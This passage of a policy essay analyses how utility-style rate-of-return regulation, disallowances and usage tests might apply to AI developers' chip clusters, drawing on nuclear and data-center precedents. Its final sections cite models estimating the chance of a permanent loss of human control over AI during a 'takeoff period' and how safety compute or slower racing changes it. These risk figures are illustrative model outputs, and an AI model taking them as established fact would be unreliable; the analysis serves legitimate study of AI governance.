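The second row resembles Jersey Central's request, and the third resembles FERC's decision. Investors who recover their money "without a return" forgo a profit and also lose the use of that money until it is repaid. Over five years, this costs them a fifth of the investment. Over the 15 years that FERC set for Forked River, it would cost them 43% at the same 8% rate. A regulator can therefore change how the loss is divided by changing the repayment period alone.

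Pennsylvania used this compromise for surplus capacity as well as for canceled projects. In a 1981 case that the U.S. Supreme Court cites in *Duquesne*, the state left an electric company's excess generating capacity out of the rate base but let the company charge customers for depreciation on all of its plants. This might not deter an AI developer for long. If a fifth of a $10 billion cluster sat idle, the developer would lose $160 million in the first year on the idle chips, because investors would still require 8% on $2 billion. But it would gain the same amount from the two-point surplus on the other $8 billion, and so break even.

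If the developer could resell the chips, investors would lose less than the table shows. A regulator that allowed full recovery would have to credit the sale price to customers, or the developer would recover part of its investment twice.

### What happened when regulators said no, and when they said yes

Between 1981 and 1991, during the nuclear construction boom, American regulators refused to let utilities recover roughly $19 billion of investment in power plants, most of it nuclear. In some of these disallowances they found that managers had failed to control costs, and in others that customers did not need the capacity.

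In a 2005 article, the economists Thomas Lyon and John Mayo tested whether disallowances reflected regulatory opportunism, the practice of encouraging a company to invest and then refusing to let it recover the cost. They reasoned that if a state commission was behaving opportunistically, every utility it regulated would become wary of investing. If it was punishing particular companies for particular mistakes, the others would have no reason to change their plans. They found that penalized utilities invested less after a disallowance, but other utilities in the same state did not.

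This suggests that investors saw most disallowances as penalties for bad projects. It doesn't prove that the penalized companies stopped wasting money, because a utility that has just lost a large sum also has less to spend on useful plant. The reassuring half of the result also depends on the state having other utilities. If Congress gave one AI developer an exclusive charter, any disallowance would fall on the only company that could build.

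South Carolina took the opposite approach in its 2007 Base Load Review Act, which let utilities charge customers for a reactor's financing costs during construction. Once the state commission had approved a project, it could not reconsider whether the project was prudent as long as the company kept to the approved schedule and budget. South Carolina Electric & Gas relied on this law when it and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper began building two more reactors at the V.C. Summer station. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners abandoned construction that July after spending about $9 billion.

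By then South Carolina Electric & Gas had raised its rates nine times for the project, and its customers had paid about $2 billion. Dominion Energy bought the utility's parent company in 2019, and regulators let it collect about $2.8 billion more of the project's cost over 20 years. The parent company's former chief executive pleaded guilty to fraud for concealing how badly construction was going.

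The South Carolina law removed much of the company's reason to stop building. Each year of construction enlarged the investment on which the company earned a return, and the commission had little power to object because it had approved the project in advance. Advance payment did not make failure inevitable, however. Customers in Georgia also paid early for two reactors of the same design at the Vogtle plant, and both were running by 2024, although years late and far over budget.

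A regulator that let AI developers earn a return during construction would face a similar problem over a shorter period. If a developer spent $10 billion at the start of a two-year project and earned 10% a year on it from the start, customers would pay $2 billion before the data center opened. If the developer then canceled the project, the regulator would still have to decide who should bear the $10 billion.

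### Deterrence and hold-up

Economists' standard argument against disallowances is that they discourage investment. A company can decline to invest before it builds, but afterward it can't get its money back by changing its mind. A regulator who wants lower prices can then refuse to pay for the plant and still have the use of it, which economists call hold-up. Investors who expect this won't pay for the plant in the first place, even if customers need it.

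Suppose a $10 billion cluster depreciates by 20% in its first year and investors require an 8% return. Owning it that year costs $2.8 billion. If it would save customers $4 billion over the same year, it is worth building. Once it is built, the chips could earn $1 billion a year elsewhere. A regulator could then cut the developer's payment, after running costs, to just over $1 billion, and the developer would still earn more by keeping the chips in service than by moving them.

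Sidak and Spulber (1996), in *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, make the legal case for investors by treating the bargain between a state and its utility as a contract. The regulator promises protection from new competitors and a chance to recover the investment and earn a competitive return. States were then opening electricity and telephone markets to competition, and Sidak and Spulber argued that governments that broke the bargain could owe the companies enormous damages. An AI developer that had filled its data centers under an exclusive charter could make a similar claim if Congress later let rivals in.

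Starr answered this kind of argument by writing that a utility invests because it expects a profit, and that the state requires it to provide service but does not tell it how. Nobody had forced Jersey Central to choose a reactor. His answer would be weaker if a government had told an AI developer which data centers to build, perhaps for national security reasons.

Both sides accept that investors will take a risk if the return is high enough. In a footnote in *Duquesne*, Rehnquist presumed that Pennsylvania's commission had raised the allowed return on equity to compensate for the chance that a prudent plant would fail. The economists Kolbe and Tye wrote an article that focused on this footnote and on whether the higher return could offset the loss. *Shedding Light on Duquesne* (Cudahy 1991), a comment by a federal appeals judge, discusses their article.

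The size of the adjustment is simple to calculate. If investors expect the regulator to exclude a fraction *q* of the rate base each year, and excluded assets are worthless to them, they break even when

(1 − *q*)(1 + *s*) = 1 + *r*

With *r* at 8%, a yearly exclusion rate of 1% requires an allowed return of 9.1%, and a rate of 5% requires 13.7%. The usual formulas for the cost of capital don't include this extra amount, because they estimate the return investors must expect on average, whereas the allowed return is what investors receive if no plant is excluded.

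The two-percentage-point gap between *s* and *r* in the worked examples would therefore encourage overbuilding only if investors expected the regulator to exclude less than about 1.8% a year, the break-even rate.

How well disallowances prevent waste depends on how well the regulator distinguishes needed compute from unneeded compute. Suppose that each year a regulator mistakenly excludes 1% of the chips customers need and correctly excludes 10% of those they don't. An allowed return of 9.1% would be enough to pay for the needed chips, while the developer would lose almost 10 cents a year on every dollar of unneeded chips. If the regulator could not tell them apart and excluded 5% of each, it would have to allow 13.7% to get the needed chips built. At that return, the developer would also break even on unneeded chips, so the threat of disallowance would no longer discourage it from buying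 them.

Hold-up should be less severe for AI chips than for reactors. A reactor can't move to another market, but a developer can rent its chips to someone else unless its charter forbids this. A developer also replaces chips so often that it needs its investors' agreement every year, so service would soon deteriorate if the regulator treated investors unfairly. The owner of a 40-year building or power plant has much less leverage, because the regulator could underpay it for decades before anything needed replacing.

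## Applying these tests to AI clusters

To apply the used-and-useful test to AI chips, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as use. Customers use a power plant when they draw electricity from it, and meters record how much. AI chips have no equivalent meter. The common measures of chip use can differ widely for the same cluster, and a developer can raise most of them without serving anyone.

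### Four measures of use

The simplest measure is the share of hours in which a chip is assigned to a job. But a job can hold a chip and do very little with it. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) explains that many clusters give each job exclusive use of its chips, and reports on a research cluster where half the jobs kept the chips' processing units less than 5% busy on average. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites work on "ghost occupancy," in which jobs hold GPUs that do nothing useful. Counting assigned hours also penalizes efficiency. If engineers made a model's software run twice as fast, chips that had been assigned 80% of the time would be assigned only 40% for the same work.

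A second measure, the share of peak arithmetic, compares the calculations a chip performs for a model with the most it could perform. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI reached only about 11% on some 500,000 GPUs, and quoted a researcher at a rival who said most competitors found it difficult to pass 40%. The headline of Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* wrongly presents this as the share of chips in use, since a chip can run all day and still reach only 11% of its peak. Tom's Hardware attributes the low figure to a mix of newer and older chips in the cluster, which made the faster chips wait for the slower ones during training.

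The share of peak arithmetic comes closest to detecting the overbuilding that Averch and Johnson described, because better engineering can replace chips. If xAI had raised its figure from 11% to 40%, it could have done the same work with little more than a quarter of the chips. But the figures are often missing or wrong. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a review of Nvidia's own clusters in which only about 20% of workloads reported the measure. One training job reported 54% when counters on the chips showed 26%, because its software had overcounted the model's calculations. They propose reading the chips directly:

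utilization = share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Matrix units do the multiplications that make up nearly all of the arithmetic in AI. Across 608 training jobs, an estimate based on counters of their activity had a correlation of 0.78 with what the software reported. A regulator could collect the counter readings without touching the developer's code, but they cannot show whether a multiplication served any purpose.

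For training in general, Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports how long servers run and how much arithmetic they do while running. For inference, *Harvest* (2026) collects figures on memory, which holds the model and the users' conversations.

| Chips | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training servers (Uptime Institute) | Share of time running | 80% |
| The same servers while running, with well-optimized models | Share of peak arithmetic | 35–45% |
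| Google and Meta (Wccftech) | Share of peak arithmetic | 46% and 43% |
| Nvidia's own clusters, training (Pedersen and colleagues) | Share of peak arithmetic | about 20% |
| xAI (The Information) | Share of peak arithmetic | about 11% |
| A cloud provider's inference cluster (*Harvest*) | Share of memory in use | 43% |
| ByteDance's production cluster (*Harvest*) | Share of memory in use | 42% |

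According to Uptime Institute's figures, a well-run training cluster delivers only 28% to 36% of its theoretical maximum over the year. A regulator that treated the rest as surplus would exclude most of the chips a competent developer needs.

Low use can also occur without any allowed return to encourage it. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) describes a survey of 385 people by the news site VentureBeat, in which 79% said their organizations' GPUs stood idle at least half the time. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* covers a report that found average use of 5% and explained that long delivery times encourage hoarding. Both the survey and the report concern businesses that use AI, so they may be weak evidence of how AI developers behave.

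A regulator could instead measure output by counting the customer requests each chip serves. But requests range from short questions to coding tasks that take hours, and a developer could raise the count by splitting long tasks or giving the service away. Revenue per chip avoids that problem because customers have to pay, but it depends on prices that the regulator itself sets.

### How idle chips disappear from the statistics

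An electric utility can run an expensive old plant when it could buy cheaper power, as some coal plant owners did, but it can't make customers use more electricity. An AI developer can use spare computing capacity itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses all its machines to serve users during the day, when demand is high, and moves some of them to research and training at night, according to its own description, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. It also offers night discounts and a free website and app, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Research can absorb a great deal of compute. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from the research institute Ai2, reports that the institute's roughly 150 researchers request two to three times as many GPUs as it has.

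DeepSeek's practice makes sense for an unregulated company, because running chips it already has costs little more than the electricity. Suppose that, for each dollar of chips, electricity costs 2 cents a year and owning the chips costs 28 cents. A training run worth 10 cents is worth doing on idle chips but does not justify buying more. A usage test cannot distinguish that run from one worth 40 cents, which would justify buying the chips.

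A hypothetical developer owns $100 billion of new chips. Paying customers use 50% of the chip-hours, necessary research uses 20%, and 30% are idle. The regulator excludes the idle share from the rate base and lets the developer earn a 10% return and recover 20% depreciation on the rest. The developer then fills the idle chips with training runs of its own choosing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
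| Chip-hours serving paying customers | 50% | 50% |
| Chip-hours on necessary research | 20% | 20% |
| Chip-hours on self-chosen runs | 0% | 30% |
| Share of hours busy | 70% | 100% |
| Share of peak arithmetic, if working chips reach 40% | 28% | 40% |
| Rate base ($ billion) | 70 | 100 |
| First-year charge to customers for chips ($ billion) | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Charge for the extra electricity ($ billion) | 0 | 0.6 |

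Customers now pay $9.6 billion more a year for the same service. The developer's depreciation is $20 billion in both cases, so its investors' return on the $100 billion rises from 1% to 10%. Revenue per chip also rises because the regulator has raised prices to cover the larger rate base. Brandeis objected to valuing power plants by their earnings for the same reason.

People who share computers have long gamed such measures. Ai2's researchers ran jobs that did nothing on GPUs to hold the chips until they needed them. *Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them, for example, 80% busy. Some users met the target by running loops of pointless calculations. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would not need pointless jobs, because its researchers could always suggest another experiment.

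### Paying customers, research and spare capacity

If the regulator counted only the chips that serve paying customers, the rate base in the example would be $50 billion, and neither self-chosen runs nor free services would enlarge it. But the rule would also exclude the chips used for research that produces the next model. The developer might also sell spare capacity for almost nothing and call the buyers paying customers. To prevent this, the regulator could count sold capacity only if the price covered the full cost of the chips and their electricity, which in the example is 30 cents a year per dollar of chips.

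Research would then need its own rules. Ai2 used to let researchers state how urgent their jobs were, and eventually every job that ran had high priority. Managers now set a budget of GPU time for each project before the jobs exist. A regulator could similarly set a yearly research budget and let the developer decide how to spend it. For any run beyond the budget, the regulator could credit customers with the market rent of the chips. At a yearly rent of 28 cents per dollar of chips, filling $30 billion of chips with such runs would cost the developer $8.4 billion a year, so it would start only the runs it thought were worth the rent.

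The developer might prefer to rent the chips to someone else, and an outsider's payment is better evidence that the chips are useful than another of the developer's own runs. Tom's Hardware reports one such deal, in which Anthropic uses xAI's mixed cluster for inference, which suits the cluster better than training does. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers suggest that some AI startups committed to more servers than they turned out to need.

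Some idle capacity is necessary, though. Electric utilities keep more generating capacity than they expect to need at the busiest hour, and their reserve margin is the excess as a percentage of that peak. Suppose the developer's customers use $50 billion of its chips on average but $65 billion at the daily peak, and the regulator allows a 15% margin for failures and surprises. That justifies about $75 billion of chips. Research needs another $20 billion on average, but if it can be done while customers are asleep, $15 billion of that can run on chips they leave free. The developer then needs about $80 billion of chips, and the regulator should exclude $20 billion instead of $30 billion.

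If the research has to run around the clock, the developer needs about $95 billion. Some research may well have to, because a large training run can occupy the same chips for months. The $15 billion difference depends on whether the research has to run continuously, an engineering question that the developer's own staff are best placed to answer.

### Reviewing later or approving first

A review after the purchase may come too late. On November 25, 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) completed a review of the 2023 and 2024 earnings of Dominion Energy, the state's largest electric utility, and set its prices for 2026 and 2027. A chip bought at the start of 2023 and depreciated evenly over five years would have lost 58% of its book value by the date of the order, and would lose the rest by the end of 2027.

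The alternative is for the regulator to approve a project before construction, often by issuing a certificate of need, which confirms that customers require the project. Virginia already uses a similar procedure for power lines. The Virginia State Corporation Commission took about nine months, from September 2024 to June 2025, to decide on lines that Dominion proposed for a data center customer in Stafford County. The commission took about as long to decide on another Dominion line and switching station that year.

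A nine-month wait for a decision matters little for a power line that will last for decades, but it can make an application for chips obsolete. If the price of equal computing capacity falls 30% a year, the chips would be about 23% cheaper after nine months, and a better chip might be on sale. A regulator could avoid some of this by approving an amount of computing capacity and letting the developer choose the chips. It could require full certificates only for buildings and power plants, where the developer has more reason to overbuild, and set a yearly allowance for chips. It would also need the power to withdraw approval if demand disappeared, which South Carolina's commission largely lacked when the state's reactor project went wrong.

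Many utilities also file long-range capacity plans. These let a regulator examine a whole building program at once, but the utility supplies most of the numbers. The Virginia State Corporation Commission found that one of Dominion's plans met the legal minimum but "may significantly understate the costs" customers faced.

With competitive bids, the regulator would rely less on the developer's cost estimates. Before the developer built a cluster, cloud companies could offer to rent it the same capacity. If the best offer would cost customers 28 cents a year per dollar of chips and the developer's own cluster would cost them 30 cents, the regulator would approve the rental. Bids would identify only the cheapest way to obtain a cluster, though, and customers may not need one.

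### Who could know what the next model needs

To judge that need two years ahead, a regulator would have to know how much compute the next model will take to train, how much better it will be, how many people will pay for it, and how much software improvements will reduce the compute used for each answer. Ai2's engineers say that forecasting research demand would require knowing the results of experiments nobody has run.

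Efficiency gains are just as hard to predict. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe 2025), a Harvard paper on data centers' electricity, gives the example of DeepSeek, whose model seemed in January 2025 to need far less energy than rival models. If other developers could match that efficiency, they might need fewer data centers, or cheaper AI might attract so many users that they needed more.

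The developer's researchers know the most about its future computing needs, but their employer profits if the regulator believes a high forecast. Chip suppliers and cloud companies see the developer's orders, but they also profit from a high forecast. Outsiders have trouble measuring even present use. Epoch AI has to estimate it from disclosures of power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and its totals combine research, training and inference. A regulator could demand the developer's internal records, which would answer many questions about current use but few about how much computing the next model will need.

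Unlike the developer, customers know how much they plan to spend. A regulator could ask them to back those plans with money, as electricity regulators have begun doing with data centers.

### Who pays when utilities build for data centers

Utilities earn a return on the plant they build for data centers, and ordinary rates spread its cost among all their customers. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data centers' rates and doubt utilities' assurances that other customers are not paying for data centers. In December 2023, for example, PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, approved $5 billion of transmission projects, partly because of data center growth in Virginia. Virginia's utilities received about half the bill, and the larger of the state's two investor-owned utilities recovers more than half of its transmission costs from households.

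Many data centers also have special contracts, which regulators often keep secret and approve in short orders with little analysis. Duke Energy's plan for one special contract became public only because a competitor sued. Duke had offered a large customer a $325 million discount and planned to recover the money from its other customers.

Forecasts can also overstate demand, because a company may ask several utilities for the same power and each may count it as future demand. The Texas utility Oncor announced 82 gigawatts of potential data center demand, equal to the peak demand of the whole Texas market in 2024. In Indiana, a utility estimated that it could spend up to $17 billion on power plants for data centers. If the data centers never arrived, other customers could have to pay for the plants.

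Because the contracts are secret, Martin and Peskoe cannot say how much cost has moved to households. Their evidence shows that utilities have a motive and an opportunity to move it. They also acknowledge that new transmission lines can benefit everyone, and that a data center could in theory pay too much. Dominion's cost study gives some support to their suspicion that costs have shifted. It found that the largest users provided a return of 6.28% on the plant serving them, lower than any other class except outdoor lighting, while the smaller customers in their former class provided 20.75%. These figures depend on how Dominion divides its costs, and the Virginia commission told the company to develop other methods.

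The commission also created a new class for very large users, with these terms from January 2027:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | Sites of at least 25 megawatts whose average use is at least 75% of their peak |
| Length of contract | 14 years, including up to four years to build up to full use |
| Minimum payment for transmission and distribution | 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum payment for generation | 60% of contracted demand |
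| Collateral | $1.5 million per megawatt, reduced by up to 70% for customers with good credit |
| Reducing contracted demand | Up to 20% free, and another 30% if another customer takes it over, each with 36 months' notice |
| Leaving early | An exit fee covering the remaining minimum payments |

The contract length and collateral requirements apply only to new customers, and some older customers are exempt from the minimum payments. When the commission set Dominion's prices, it also counted only the forecast data center spending that was linked to signed service agreements or construction letters. It stressed that this was not a disallowance, since Dominion could recover further spending later if that spending proved reasonable and prudent.

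These terms reduce but don't eliminate the risk to other customers. Suppose Dominion built a 40-year power plant for one data center, which paid the 60% minimum for 14 years and then left. If its charges matched the plant's costs, the data center would have covered about 21% of the depreciation, and other customers or shareholders would bear the rest unless Dominion found another buyer for the power. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the commission for delaying its decision on how to divide generation costs until Dominion's 2027 case.

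In early 2025 the Indiana utility was proposing stricter terms, with a 90% minimum payment for 20 years. Amazon objected that data centers would bear nearly all the risk while the utility kept the profit, and argued that the utility could instead buy power on the market or through short-term contracts. Martin and Peskoe also favor competition. They would let data centers buy power from other suppliers or build their own supply off the grid, so that a utility's captive customers would not be involved.

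Minimum payments for power make an AI regulator's job harder. A developer that must pay for most of its contracted power whether or not it uses it can run idle chips at very little extra cost, which makes it even easier to fill them with unnecessary work.

### Could AI customers make similar commitments?

A regulator could apply the same idea to a developer by adding chips to the rate base only after customers had signed contracts for their output. Suppose the developer wants to buy $10 billion of chips that last five years, and customers sign three-year contracts with 85% minimum payments. Those contracts would cover $5.1 billion of the depreciation, or about half, compared with a fifth for the power plant. The commitment is more effective for chips because a contract of ordinary length covers more of their short lives. The developer's own training runs would not count toward the requirement.

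Businesses might not want to sign a three-year commitment if an open model could match the developer's best system in six months, unless the commitment included access to later models at prices that fell with the market. Monthly subscribers could not sign one, so the regulator would have to estimate their demand from past sales. In a shortage, customers might reserve more capacity than they needed, as businesses have done with GPUs. Collateral and exit fees would discourage this.

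A developer could also offer large customers discounts to sign contracts and recover the cost from its small subscribers, much as Duke planned to do. Martin and Peskoe would replace special contracts with public tariffs that offer every data center the same terms, and a regulator of AI could require the same for large customers. The regulator would also have to scrutinize contracts with cloud companies that own part of the developer, since those companies might sign for capacity they did not need if the developer bought more of their chips in return.

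Customer commitments could limit the compute that serves large businesses. But customers cannot commit to buying the results of experiments before anyone knows what they are, so the regulator would still have to set the research budget by judgment.

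## Regulated building compared with the present race

Companies are building more data centers than ever, although no regulator guarantees a return on them. If competition also leads to waste, a regulated developer could overbuild and still waste less than an unregulated one.

### What companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion. That is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

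These companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including $1.3 trillion for leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the money is not for data centers (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Among developers, Anthropic had announced more than $180 billion of compute commitments, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's prospectus then disclosed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started.

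This spending has used up most of the big companies' spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

### Why unregulated companies may build too much

One reason developers overbuild in the present race is rivalry for the lead. Suppose two developers compete for a market lead worth $60 billion, and each has an even chance of winning it. If one spends an extra $10 billion on compute and raises its chance to 75%, its expected winnings rise by $15 billion. If the other does the same, both are back to an even chance and each is $10 billion poorer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this business stealing, because a developer improves its odds by reducing its rivals' odds, without enlarging the prize.

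Developers also build spare compute because they fear a shortage. They order most of their compute well before they use it, so they have to guess how much they will need. Suppose each dollar of missing compute loses a developer 84 cents of profit because disappointed customers leave for good, while each dollar of idle compute costs 28 cents. The developer does best with enough compute to meet demand in three cases out of four (84 / (84 + 28) = 0.75), so it will usually have idle chips even though it made the right decision.

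Finance can also be too cheap for a developer if someone else takes part of the risk, as Broadcom does by guaranteeing much of the debt on the Google chips leased to Anthropic. If such support cut a developer's cost of capital from 8% to 6%, a dollar of compute would seem to cost 26 cents a year instead of 28. This distortion is much weaker than in the first worked example of regulation, where compute seemed to cost 18 cents.

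### Evidence that the capacity is needed

Companies that sell computing report a shortage. Microsoft said in July that new capacity was "immediately monetized" and that demand still exceeded supply (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in a year, which its chief executive attributed to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services (Pichai, 2026, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google was also using other companies' capacity to serve large customers, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). When Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October, it blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers.

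This is good evidence against a general surplus in mid-2026, but weaker support for commitments that extend into the 2030s and beyond. Some of the demand comes from developers that are losing money and spending their investors' cash. Efficiency gains could also quickly reduce the number of chips needed. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as expecting its AI agent, Muse, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If other services improved as fast, companies would have surplus chips unless people used AI about ten times as much. Stanciuc reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off.

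### How much each regime would build

The model of the monopoly developer also shows what competitors would build under the same assumptions about staff and demand. If competition pushes the price down to cost, customers pay 25% less and buy 3.16 times as much as they would under a monopoly.

The last row of the table gives a hypothetical case in which three developers each expect to win half of all customers, so together they build capacity for 150% of the market.

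| | Compute owned ($ billion) | Compute in the cheapest mix for the same output ($ billion) | Output (monopolist = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated monopolist | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Chartered developer with a 10% allowed return | 302 | 242 | 2.42 |
| Competitors that forecast demand correctly | 316 | 316 | 3.16 |
| Competitors that each expect half the market | 474 | 316 | 3.16 |

Competitors that forecast correctly own slightly more compute than the chartered developer but waste none of it. Competitors that overestimate demand have $158 billion of surplus, which costs $44 billion a year to own. The chartered developer's $60 billion of excess adds $3.3 billion a year to the cost of its service, about one-thirteenth as much. The added cost is small relative to the excess because the extra chips replace some of its staff.

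The comparison makes regulation look better than it is in two ways. It leaves out that competitors with idle chips would cut prices to get them used, so customers would get some benefit from the overbuilding. It also assumes that the chartered developer still has to attract customers, whereas one with captive customers could charge them for unused compute.

### Who pays if demand disappoints

In the present race, shareholders bear the first losses. Meta's shares fell 8% after its July results. 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026) quotes an asset manager who blamed the drop partly on Meta's lack of a clear plan to rent out computing capacity.

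Lenders and partners share the risk. Meta is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease. The debt for Anthropic's chips is about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If the chips and the rent repaid only $25 billion, and the junior notes absorbed losses first, the junior noteholders would lose all $4.5 billion. The other $6 billion of losses would fall on Broadcom or the senior lenders, depending on how much Broadcom's support covered.

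Under rate-of-return regulation, customers pay for unused capacity unless the regulator disallows the cost. If the developer with a revenue requirement of $62 billion sells 30% less than forecast and saves $6 billion in operating costs as a result, it must collect $56 billion from 70% of the expected sales. Its price therefore rises by 29%, which could drive away still more customers. An unregulated developer with idle chips and rivals would more likely cut its price.

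### How fast a mistake is corrected

Some of today's contracts are easy to leave. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX could cost up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or about two and a half to four months' rent. If Anthropic left because it needed less compute, it would avoid much of the cost of switching.

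A little under half of Meta's $800 billion in commitments is for data center leases that have not started. Meta may have to pay rent on them for decades, however quickly investors mark down its shares.

Either kind of developer can correct for buying too many chips by not replacing them as they wear out. An unregulated developer has a reason to stop buying as soon as new chips no longer pay for themselves. A chartered developer with captive customers has a reason to keep buying until its regulator objects, which may not happen until the next rate case. After a financial panic, lenders might refuse to finance even chips that customers needed. Regulation could do better then, because a developer with a steady regulated income could keep building.

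### One chartered developer or several regulated rivals

A single chartered developer would have no domestic rival to race and no reason to duplicate a competitor's training runs. But its regulator would see only one forecast of demand and could not check it against a competitor's.

If several regulated developers compete and customers can switch freely, the developers will rarely earn enough to reach the limit on returns, and they will behave much as they do now. The worst arrangement would let each developer recover the cost of everything it built in the race. If customers could not switch and all $474 billion of compute in the table entered the rate base, customers would owe $142 billion a year for chips, compared with about $88 billion in a competitive market for the chips they needed.

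A regulator of several developers would have one advantage over them, because it could add up their forecasts. If three companies each applied to build for half the market, the regulator would know that at least one forecast was wrong.

### From spare chips to AI risk

Spare chips make another training run cheap, because the developer pays only for the extra electricity. At the earlier figures for owning and powering chips, using $10 billion of chips for three months costs $750 million, but only $50 million if the chips would otherwise sit idle. Spare chips also make it cheap to run more copies of a model, including copies that help with AI research. Managers might approve a risky experiment at $50 million that they would have rejected at $750 million.

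Idle chips also let a developer expand its research suddenly. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of usage tests used 20% of its chip-hours for necessary research and left 30% idle. If it switched the idle chips to research, it could multiply its research computing by 2.5 overnight. The same increase would take about eight months of ordinary growth if its compute doubled every six months. Outsiders who judged the developer by its past research would have little warning.

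Spare chips could do safety research instead. Gan models that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. One developer passes through a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate the engineering in AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The developer divides its compute among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Its compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months. Capability research speeds up progress in proportion to the square root of the compute it uses. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous, at a rate of

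learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan sets its probability at full speed to 75%, based on an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tests 25%.

The regulator in the model can take compute for safety from customers or from capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the probability falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Taking the compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays better service. Capability research is the better source if customers would use less than about 63.5% of the compute after the period ends, though that threshold depends on how much compute research already uses. Gan concludes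 that Anthropic's accounts favor slowing capability research.

Gan takes the total amount of compute as given, so the model cannot show whether regulation would create a surplus, but its equations can be used to estimate what a surplus would do. The table below adds 25% to the developer's compute, the same proportional excess as in the first worked example. In one row, 6% of the surplus goes to safety, because Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The last two rows have no surplus and show a regulator slowing construction.

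| | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe, 75% case | Chance of catastrophe, 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surplus | 18.0 | 75% | 25% |
| Surplus all in capability research | 15.8 | 79% | 28% |
| Surplus 94% in capability, 6% in safety | 15.9 | 76% | 26% |
| Surplus all in safety research | 18.0 | 41% | 11% |
| Compute doubles every 12 months, not six | 22.5 | 71% | 23% |
| Compute stops growing | 31.7 | 63% | 19% |

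In these calculations, the risk depends far more on how the developer uses its surplus chips than on whether it has any. Putting about 9% of the surplus into safety research would offset the danger from faster progress, and putting all of it there would reduce the risk more than halting construction completely. Surplus chips that sit idle or serve customers leave the risk unchanged.

The benefit of safety research is largely an assumption. Gan set the productivity of this research so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The table also measures safety computing against the original stock of chips, while Gan's formula uses its share of the enlarged stock. Gan's method would give 47% instead of 41% in the 75% case, and 81% instead of 79% if the whole surplus went to capability research. The model assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research,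 which is difficult because safety work sometimes makes models more capable. It also omits the profit motive and assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period.

A real developer would probably favor capability over safety when allocating surplus chips. According to StatementDog's summary, Google allocates its own chips first to its most advanced AI work and then to products such as Search and YouTube. A regulator that wanted developers to use surplus chips for safety would have to require it.

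### Racing, restraint and the number of developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses the same takeoff period but lets each developer choose how much compute to put into capability research. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total danger (the monthly risks added up over the takeoff period) by at least

*Nd* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of developers and *d* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of what all the developers stand to gain, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With Gan's numbers for three developers, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. They finish in 18 months with a 75%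 chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the developers' joint interest would use a threshold of 0.25%, stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%.

With only one developer, the second term disappears and the formula gives the same 0.25%. On this reasoning, an exclusive charter could reduce AI risk much more than surplus compute would raise it. But the charter would have to cover every serious competitor. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule and the others remain free to race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

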